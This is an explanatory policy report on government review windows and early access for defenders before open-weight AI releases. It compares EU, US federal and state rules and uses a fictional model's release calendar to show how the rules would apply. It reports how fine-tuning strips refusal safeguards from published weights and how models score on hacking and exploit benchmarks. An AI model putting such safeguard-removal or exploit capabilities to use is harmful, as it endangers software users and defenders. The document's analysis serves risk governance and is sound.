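# Government consultation windows and early access for defenders before open-weight AI releases

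## What is a review window before open-weight release?

A review window is a period before an AI model's release in which a government, or the people who defend software and infrastructure, can use the model. The US government and several AI developers set up versions of this in 2026, after new models had become markedly better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Review windows matter most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers cannot take these models back after publication, so the review has to happen first.

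### Weights, hosting and publication

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code. "Open-weight" is therefore usually more accurate than "open source". Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey guided by more than 100 experts, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

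With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and users send requests and receive answers. The provider can update safety filters, monitor use, cut off a customer or shut the system down (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). These controls are imperfect, since customers can override a hosted model's guardrails by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). But a provider who discovers the abuse can still act on it.

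Publishing the weights ends that control. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the loss as permanent because people can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them on private systems without monitoring. Websites that host models can delete them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a real obstacle for casual misusers, but deletion doesn't remove copies on private disks.

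The Chinese company Z.ai published its model GLM-5.3 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 28 August 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The model's page there, also titled *GLM-5.3*, has shown 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 quantized versions, which are compressed copies that need less memory. No recall could reach that many copies, although downloads are not the same as users.

The safeguards built into released weights are weak. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but Tse and colleagues cite research in which a handful of harmful examples undid this training. Methods that try to erase dangerous knowledge from a model have failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. A model's size gives some protection. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and Cornelißen puts the minimum for running it at 217 gigabytes, more than most home computers have. But it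 takes only one capable team to remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for anyone to download.

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't take them back afterwards. Waiting therefore preserves the choice, but it also has downsides, including for defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, to investigate a break-in after the guardrails of US frontier models had blocked the work. Delaying such a model would have hurt Hugging Face, which was not on anyone's list of early-access partners.

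### Why the timing of access matters

Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. By the company's own figures, scores rose between versions from 77.2 to 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and from 24.4 to 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* concludes that Z.ai had not intended the larger jump. On the defensive side, Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

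A model's release therefore starts a race between defenders and attackers. Defenders have to find a flaw, fix it and get users to install the fix, while an attacker needs only one machine without it. Early access can let defenders fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Through its Project Glasswing programme, the US company Anthropic gave selected partners access to its model Mythos Preview before release. According to *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), Mozilla reportedly used it to fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, roughly ten times the number found with Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6.

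Because Mythos Preview was a hosted model, Anthropic could have kept the number of users small or put stronger filters on the public version if the repairs had gone slowly. The developer of an open-weight model can postpone publication, but once it publishes the weights, attackers get the same model the defenders had and can use it unobserved.

People disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from wide access in the long run. Anthropic rejects the claim that wide access necessarily favours defenders. It thinks wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers, and its main worry is biology. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* calls safe open-weight models public goods, but accepts that release is irreversible and proposes staged releases and support for defenders. Either view is compatible with giving defenders a head start.

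### Four kinds of intervention

Rules and voluntary programmes use four instruments before release, each requiring more of the developer than the last. They are easiest to tell apart by what happens when the authority does not respond and when it objects.

A notification duty requires a developer to tell an authority about a model before releasing it. The authority can use the information to prepare, but the developer does not have to wait for a reply. The developer can release the model even if the authority objects, unless another law gives the authority power to intervene.

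A consultation window is a fixed period before release when the government may examine the model and comment, but not forbid release. If the government doesn't object, the developer publishes the model when the period ends. If it objects, the developer can strengthen the safeguards, postpone the release or go ahead regardless. The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), offers a voluntary version with up to 30 days of government access.

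Defender early access lets people who protect software and infrastructure use the model before the public has it. The developer can run such a programme alone, in which case the authority's silence or objection has no formal effect. If a government helps choose the participants, it may object to one of them, but this gives it no control over the publication date. Early access also places a different burden on the developer, which must give a working model to outsiders who could misuse or leak it.

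Hosted services can continue this arrangement indefinitely. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber checks who its users are before giving them stronger capabilities, and *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) reports that OpenAI has described expanding it to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. With an open-weight model, defenders' privileged access ends the day the weights are published.

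If a licence is required, releasing a model without one is unlawful. If the government doesn't respond, the developer must keep waiting unless the law treats a missed deadline as consent. An objection blocks the release, subject to any appeal. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that mandatory safety reviews are ineffective without a ban on models that fail them. It also quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who gives the usual reply that published weights spread around the world in minutes and a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. Both arguments make the timing of the decision critical for open weights. A provider can obey a late order by switching off a hosted model, but an order issued after weights are published can't remove the copies others have downloaded.

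### One model on the calendar

Suppose a company wants to release a fictional model, Heron, with open weights, and agrees to both a consultation window and early access for defenders.

| Date | Event | Who can use Heron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Training ends | The developer |
| 8 March | The developer tells the government about Heron | The developer |
| 10 March to 8 April | The government tests Heron for 30 days | The developer and government testers |
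| 9 April to 6 May | Defenders search their own software for flaws for 28 days | The developer and selected defenders |
| 7 May | The developer publishes the weights | Anyone |

Under a notification duty alone, the company could have published on 9 March. A consultation window delays publication to 9 April, and early access for defenders then delays it to 7 May. Under a licensing rule, publishing even on that date would require government approval. With both delays, the public waits 60 days from the notice, twice the length of the government's test. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* suggests that the US order also makes the public wait beyond the government's test, since public release typically follows a separate phase for partners.

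The government testers want to know how dangerous Heron could become in capable hands. Ordinary tests of inputs and outputs give only a lower bound, because an adversary will modify an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues recommend simulated tampering, in which testers fine-tune the model or edit its weights to draw out the worst it can do. This requires full access to the weights. On 8 April the government has an assessment of Heron, but none of the flaws that Heron can find in other people's software have been fixed.

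Defenders, such as banks and browser makers, need a list of the flaws in their own code and enough days to repair them. They have little use for Heron's rank among other models. At the end of the review window, they have patches or a backlog of unrepaired flaws.

Either stage can exist without the other, and there was an example of each in the summer of 2026. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners worked with the model. This was defender early access on the company's own initiative. Sources differ on how much access other customers had during that time. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped to write, say that broader access followed the partners' evaluation. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the model as available through Z.ai's hosted service before the weights were released, and eWeek describes only the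 sensitive exploit features as restricted to partners. If the last two accounts are right, the partners' advantage over other customers was mainly access to those features.

Governments tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, before its weights were released. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe type of exploit on any of 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. But it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Because of how the model was hosted, the testers could run only a selection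 of tests, which fell well short of the tampering that Tse and colleagues recommend. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released the weights. The testing let officials measure the model's capabilities, but it did not give defenders a period of exclusive access.

### Protection and pressure

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) sets a demanding standard for claims that a review window protects anyone. A reviewer should name the groups a delay affects, list the substitutes open to each, and state what protection can be in place by what date. A substitute is another model, obtained by any route, that gives an adequate version of the same capability. Heron's 28 days help a bank only if it finds and repairs its flaws by 7 May and the attackers who threaten it have no substitute in the meantime. AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed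 models released four to seven months earlier. So a new open-weight model can have capabilities that a closed model already offered, although the closed model's provider may monitor its use.

A formally optional review becomes a de facto licence when developers cannot in practice release a model without the government's assent. Heron's developer is free to publish once the consultation ends, whatever the government thinks of the model. But it would find a request for a few more weeks hard to refuse if it wants government contracts or fears what officials could do with other powers. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) has called the US order a voluntary framework with mandatory implications.

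Most of the evidence from 2026 on both questions comes from hosted models. Their providers can make changes after release if defenders fall behind or officials object, so a smooth review of a hosted model is weak evidence that the same number of days would be enough before weights go public.

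## What must developers tell governments in advance under EU law and the 2023 US order?

Lawmakers have relied most on the notification duty, the lightest of the four instruments. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, about their most capable models. A 2023 US executive order briefly required something similar. Neither makes developers wait for an answer before releasing a model. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model or, in urgent cases, keep it off the market.

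### The notice owed to the Commission

The AI Act has regulated general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, since 2 August 2025. Its strictest rules for them cover models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

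A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, the short pieces of text a model learns from. Suppose Heron, the fictional model from the previous section, has 200 billion parameters and learned from 10 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU threshold. The Act also counts computing used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data, so a model can cross the threshold after its main training run.

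*Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, requires the developer to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity for a large training run well in advance, and according to the Act's recitals, they should know before training ends whether the model will meet the threshold. Heron's developer told the government about the model on 8 March, a week after training ended, which would probably have been months late under Article 52.

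However, an early notice tells the Commission little more than that a powerful model is coming. The developer has to send only the information that shows the model meets the threshold, which in practice is mostly an estimate of computing power. At that stage it has no test results to show what the model can do, and Article 52 doesn't require it to say whether it will publish the weights.

The developer can contest the classification when it sends the notice. It might argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced models despite the amount of computing used to train it. If the Commission agrees, the extra obligations end when the Commission informs the developer. If the Commission disagrees, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The Act doesn't suspend a release while the Commission considers these arguments.

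The Commission can also designate a model that no one has reported to it, or one below the threshold whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. If it designates a model on the second ground, the developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. If the weights are already public, the developer takes on new duties after designation but still cannot control existing copies.

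### Why open-source models still need a notice

The Act exempts some open-source developers from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, supplying documentation to companies that build on the model and, if they are based outside the EU, appointing an EU representative. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone use, modify and share the model, and the developer must not monetise it. Some open-weight models do not qualify even below the threshold, for example because large commercial users have to pay.

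The open-source exemptions don't cover the notice under Article 52, and they end once a model has systemic risk. The European Commission states that developers of such models must meet every obligation, whether or not the model is open-source. The exemptions are based on the idea that publishing a model already makes it transparent. Publication can't replace advance notice, however, because the transparency and the risk begin on the same day.

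Giving the weights away doesn't take a developer outside the Act either. A model reaches the EU market when the developer first makes it available there in the course of a commercial activity, whether through a download or a paid service. This also applies to companies based outside the EU, although it may be harder to enforce against them.

The rules have a larger gap for people who modify someone else's model. The Commission treats them as responsible for a new model only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training compute, which for Heron would be 4 × 10^24 operations. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less, so someone could turn Heron into a more dangerous model and publish it without having to send the Commission a new notice. The original developer therefore has to consider such modifications before release.

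### What the Code of Practice adds

Most of the information that would help an authority judge a model comes later, under a voluntary code. Independent experts wrote *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and the European Commission lets developers show that they comply with the Act by following it. The signatories include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the French open-weight developer Mistral AI, but not Meta, Moonshot or Z.ai. The Code's deadlines don't bind companies that haven't signed. According to the Commission's answers about the Code, these companies must show compliance by other adequate means and report their measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

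The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, requires two main documents. One is a Safety and Security Framework, the developer's general policy for assessing and reducing systemic risks. A signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It must then give the AI Office access within five business days. A developer that gives notice before training must therefore send its framework long before release. But if the model crosses the threshold only during late fine-tuning, the framework may reach the AI Office about a week before release.

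The framework must describe whether, and by what process, input from outside actors, including governments, affects the decision to release a model. This is the closest the Code comes to a consultation window. A signatory could state that government input plays no part, or it could promise to give the AI Office 30 days to comment and would then have to do so.

The other document, the Model Report, covers a particular model and contains the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, the test results and how the developer obtained them, and a description of the safeguards and their limits. For each relevant test, the developer must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The developer must also compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when testers draw out its full capabilities. This comparison matters most for open-weight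 models. Smaller companies may provide less detail.

A signatory must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The signatory may take up to 15 business days longer if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must justify the release and describe any material changes the model makes to the wider risk landscape, but the full test results can follow. If Heron's developer published the weights on 7 May, the full report could arrive near the end of the month, after people had had three weeks to download and modify the model.

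The deadline is even less helpful when a developer starts with hosted access and publishes the weights later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. The first hosted access in the EU places the model on the market, so the Model Report is due then. The Code requires signatories to update the report when something materially undermines their justification for the release, such as a change in the model's "affordances". Publishing the weights should count as such a change because it lets users retrain the model and run it without monitoring.

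It is less clear when that update is due. If a deliberate change to the model triggers an update, the Code requires developers to finish it before release. Publishing weights changes who controls the model but not the model itself, so this requirement may not apply. A cautious developer would finish the new assessment before publishing. The Commission could remove the doubt by stating that publishing weights counts as a deliberate change to the model.

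The Code also requires signatories to protect a model against theft only until they publish its weights. It lifts this security commitment for any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, so one company's open release can reduce the protection that other companies must give their closed models.

### Whether anything makes the developer wait

Neither Article 52 nor the Code requires a developer to wait for the Commission's reply. The AI Office has no duty to respond during the two-week gap between confirming a framework and releasing a model, and its silence has no legal effect. A company that already has a framework in place may not face this delay for its next model.

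Under the Code, signatories must assess a model fully before placing it on the market, and may proceed only if they find its systemic risks acceptable by criteria they have set themselves. If the risks are too high, the developer must add safeguards and reassess the risks, or hold the model back. The Code suggests delaying the publication of weights as one safeguard. A careful signatory might therefore wait for months, but the decision would be its own.

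The value of advance information also depends on whether the AI Office has enough staff to use it. In a statement published with the Code, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter called for 100 staff in the Commission's AI safety unit. They had assumed that the systemic-risk rules would cover about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years. If that many models crossed the threshold, the number of notices would make the few dangerous models harder to spot.

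### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance, beyond what developers send on their own. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this power as the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office can't judge compliance without reliable information about models. *Article 92* lets the Office test a model if the documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, but it must first consult a board of member states' representatives.

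The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to the weights, source code and hosting infrastructure for these tests, and require the developer to switch off logs that would reveal what the testers do. The Commission therefore has a legal basis for the simulated tampering that testing an open-weight model calls for, but its tests don't pause a release.

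*Article 93*, again in the European Commission's text, lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also request new safeguards if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, as copied on ai-act-law.eu, allows fines of up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request.

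Since 10 August 2026, the implementing regulation has also let the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases to prevent a developer from making a model available on the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act, and the Commission must have preliminary grounds for finding that the developer has broken the Act. The danger posed by a model is not enough on its own, although failing to reduce a systemic risk could itself be the breach.

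Under this emergency power, a developer can release a model without permission unless the Commission acts, whereas a licensing system would require approval first. The power may be open to legal challenge. The implementing regulation rests on two provisions of the Act, one on arrangements for evaluations and one on procedures for fines, and a developer that received an order could argue that neither lets the Commission create a power to block releases. The Commission could answer that the Act already allows it to restrict and recall models, and that an interim order ensures it can do so in time.

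For open weights, these powers are most useful before publication. But the AI Office is most likely to learn of a danger from the Model Report, which is due only at release. To act in time, the Office would have to learn of the danger through its own requests or informal contact with the developer.

The Commission also prefers informal contact. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, but *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a Commission answer on the change, calls technical compliance dialogues a "first tool of choice". The AI Office had held such dialogues for a year and planned to continue or intensify them, keeping its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. These conversations could give the AI Office early information that the Model Report doesn't provide, from developers willing to talk.

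The EU amended the AI Act just before these powers began. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amending regulation, known as the digital omnibus, was published on 24 July and took effect three days later. The Commission's consolidated text marks no changes to Articles 52, 91, 92 or 93. The omnibus postponed deadlines for high-risk AI systems, which a different part of the Act covers, but the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL says the AI Office's enforcement powers still started on time. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the omnibus also made the AI Office solely responsible for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This strengthens supervision of a developer's chatbot, for example, but creates no new review before weights are released.

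### The US reporting duty of 2023

The Biden administration tied its reporting duty to a model's development instead of its release. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were large, broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws.

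The definition suited open-weight models well because it included models that someone could easily modify to become dangerous, even if the developer had added safeguards against misuse.

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Heron, at 1.2 × 10^25, would have been exempt. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, because officials worried that much smaller models could be dangerous in that field. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' existence, location and total computing power.

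Companies had to report "on an ongoing basis" on their current and planned training and how they protected it from attack. They also had to report who owned and possessed the model weights and how they kept the weights secure. Finally, they had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and the steps they took in response. Until official testing guidance existed, these results had to include any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software exploits, influence operations and a model's ability to copy itself.

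The US order could have given officials much more information before release than the EU notice, including test results. But it set no deadline relative to the release date, so a company could publish a model before officials had studied its results. The reporting provisions gave the government no power to object, and they made no exception for open weights. Information about who held the weights and how they protected them was useful only while the weights remained private.

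The order separately commissioned a study on the release of model weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, concluded in July 2024 that the government should monitor the risks of open-weight models but not yet restrict them.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security piloted the reporting system with a survey and proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. The rule would have required companies to report each quarter if they had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions, which they would have had 30 days to answer. Officials would have known about most large models before they existed, but quarterly reports would have been poorly suited to catching late changes of plan, such as a decision to publish the weights.

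The bureau never finalised the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policies, now marks it as defunct. The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports on training, weight security and test results. Companies planning an open-weight release no longer had to report this information to the federal government under the order, though they could still share it voluntarily.

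### State laws in California and New York

California has filled part of the gap with public disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must also publish a general safety framework.

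Large developers send summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally directly to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These summaries could reveal a dangerous capability before release, but the law doesn't require a report on each model in advance. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

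SB 53 has no exception for open weights. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing weights. Giving a model to outsiders mainly to evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. Defender early access may well count, because a bank that uses the model to search its own software for flaws isn't evaluating the model. An open-weight developer's transparency report might then be due when defenders get access, some weeks before the public can download the weights.

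New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and legislators amended in 2026, takes much the same approach. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that ban, so New York, like California, can require disclosure and impose fines but cannot decide whether a model is released.

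### How the rules compare

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Timing | Duty to wait | Power to stop release | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 52 | Training above 10^25 operations | European Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing the model will | None | Yes, through Article 93 or an urgent interim order | Covered, even if open-source |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Placing a systemic-risk model on the EU market | AI Office | Model Report by release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | None, but the developer must find the risks acceptable | None of its own; the Commission's powers apply | Covered; timing unclear if weights follow hosted access |
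| Executive Order 14110 (revoked in 2025) | Training above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 on mainly biological data | US federal government | Ongoing, from the planning stage | None | None | Covered |
| Commerce Department proposal of 2024 (never final) | Training above 10^26 operations, done or planned within six months | Bureau of Industry and Security | Quarterly | None | None | Covered |
| California, SB 53 | Release of a model trained above 10^26 operations | The public; some risk summaries go to the state | Before or at release | None | None | Covered |
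| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Release of a model trained above 10^26 operations | The public; incident reports go to the state | Before or at release | None | None | Covered |

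## What does the 2026 US executive order offer, and does it cover open weights?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government access to their models but doesn't oblige them to do anything. He signed it sixteen months after revoking a 2023 order that required reports about models. The new order doesn't distinguish between open-weight and closed models, but the framework officials then wrote to carry it out reportedly applies only to closed ones. Officials have refused to publish that framework.

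### Which models the order covers

Section 3 of the order gave three departments until 1 August to produce a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. The departments are the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA).

Under the first clause of the White House text, the benchmarks measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model that reaches a threshold counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House. The wording leaves unclear whether the NSA's director only sets the threshold or also decides whether each model meets it.

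The order covers models based only on their cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The 2023 order had a special threshold for biological models.

Developers can't determine on their own whether the order covers their model. The company behind Heron, the fictional open-weight model from the earlier sections, could estimate the number of operations used in training and compare it with the EU's published threshold. Under the US order, it has to ask the agencies, which share their assessments only "as appropriate". It would also need to know which version of Heron they assess. Heron might fall below the threshold as delivered but exceed it after someone else fine-tunes it for a week, and the order doesn't require testers to fine-tune the model.

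### When the 30 days run

Under the second clause, the voluntary framework should let developers ask whether a model is covered, then give the government up to 30 days' access before the model goes to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to select those partners. The partners' early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

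Many accounts say instead that the 30 days run before public release. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* says this in its headline, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) describes access "for up to 30 days before they're released". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the clause correctly but later refers to a review before public release.

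The order limits the length of the government's stage in Heron's calendar but sets no length for the partners' access. Heron chose to give defenders 28 days, and three days or six months would have been just as consistent with the order. The misreading leaves out the defenders' stage, so Heron's weights could go public on 9 April, and defenders would get either nothing or a share of the government's 30 days.

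This gap matters more for open weights than for hosted models, because defenders' head start ends the day the weights are published, and under the order the developer decides how long that head start lasts.

The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could offer a week. The clause doesn't require the government to share its findings, and it describes no procedure for raising an objection. It also doesn't define "access", so a developer could satisfy it with a hosted version of the model, which wouldn't allow the full tampering tests described earlier.

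### What the disclaimer protects

Under the third clause, nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. Open-weight developers publish and distribute their models, so Heron's developer needs no permission under this order, whatever the NSA concludes about the model.

The government may still be able to block a model under other laws, because the disclaimer limits only how officials may read section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' other legal powers. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. Under section 5, the order also creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court. If a review of Heron ran to 45 days, the company could withdraw but couldn't sue under the order.

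According to the Congressional Research Service, a voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

### How 90 days became 30

Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. According to the lobbying firm BGR, that draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The other notable change was to add the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the departments must consult. The draft had named only the head of the Commerce Department's standards institute.

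Heron's weights would have come out on 21 April after a 14-day review and on 6 July after a 90-day review, compared with 7 May under the signed order. Defenders get 28 days in all three cases, so the dispute over the review's length was about how long the developer and the public wait.

The Next Web calls the draft order's 90-day testing mandatory, but BGR describes it as a voluntary window that the signed order only shortened. BGR's account is more convincing because BGR compares the wording of the two versions. Its managing director Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the change a "minor win" for the technology industry and considered the order otherwise much the same. He said the industry still feared that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

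### What is known of the August framework

On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework had been complete by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, staff from these companies and others, including Meta and Nvidia, went through it at the White House.

It is less clear who has joined, because the government has published no list of participants. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. But Forlini (2026) described the document that day as the "current draft", so they may have agreed to something unfinished. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings. Semafor reports industry concern that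 firms without a briefing won't opt in because they know too little about the terms.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest description of the framework's contents, citing unnamed people. They said that only closed-source models can count as covered frontier models. Such a model must also be state of the art and pose a national security risk, but the framework doesn't clearly define either condition. Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026) adds that performance on cybersecurity and hacking benchmarks determines whether a model is state of the art. His sources expected the framework to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX.

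The "state of the art" standard rises as models improve, so a model just behind the leaders could fall outside it while being more dangerous than anything covered a year earlier. Since leading open-weight models trail closed ones by some months on cyber tasks, many might go unreviewed even without an exemption. How this definition fits with the NSA's classified threshold isn't public.

During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and "employees" would have limited access. Nolan reads "employees" as the developer's own staff, but it could equally mean government employees, since the order calls for protection against insider risks when the government has access. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

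Officials also asked companies to submit models as close to release as possible. That would suit open weights, because the government would test nearly the same model the developer later publishes. But it would leave little time to add safeguards if the tests went badly.

### Requests for the text, and the refusals

The order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework, and doesn't require officials to publish either. The White House official acknowledged in August that the framework was unclassified, but said this did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two defences of the secrecy: that it protects national security and that the document is still evolving.

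Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask for the specific criteria for assessing models and to question the basis for the export controls on Anthropic, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reported further pressure from Democrats on 6 October. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a more drastic remedy, a bill that would replace voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

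Outside Congress, more than two dozen groups signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They ranged from the liberal Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity.

The most persistent attempt to obtain the framework's details has been a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy. It requested the records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government documents, and sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, participants, terms and legal basis, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (2026), by the editor of Tech Policy Press, supports the nonprofit's motion for a court order to speed up disclosure.

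In September, the government sent Protect Democracy 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote that these revealed the government's AI evaluation framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October, the National Cyber Director's office refused to release the key documents despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

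An index that came with the refusal describes what the government is withholding. As Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises it, the office withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages:

- a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of the executive order, dated 24 May;
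- 28 emails and letters, dated 25 June to 17 September, that tell AI companies which trusted partners may use a covered model before release.

The index shows that a finished text exists and is short. One of the exemptions the government claimed for the framework covers only classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August unless someone classified the document later. The only record the government identified on the framework's legal basis is the May draft, which is older than the order. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November.

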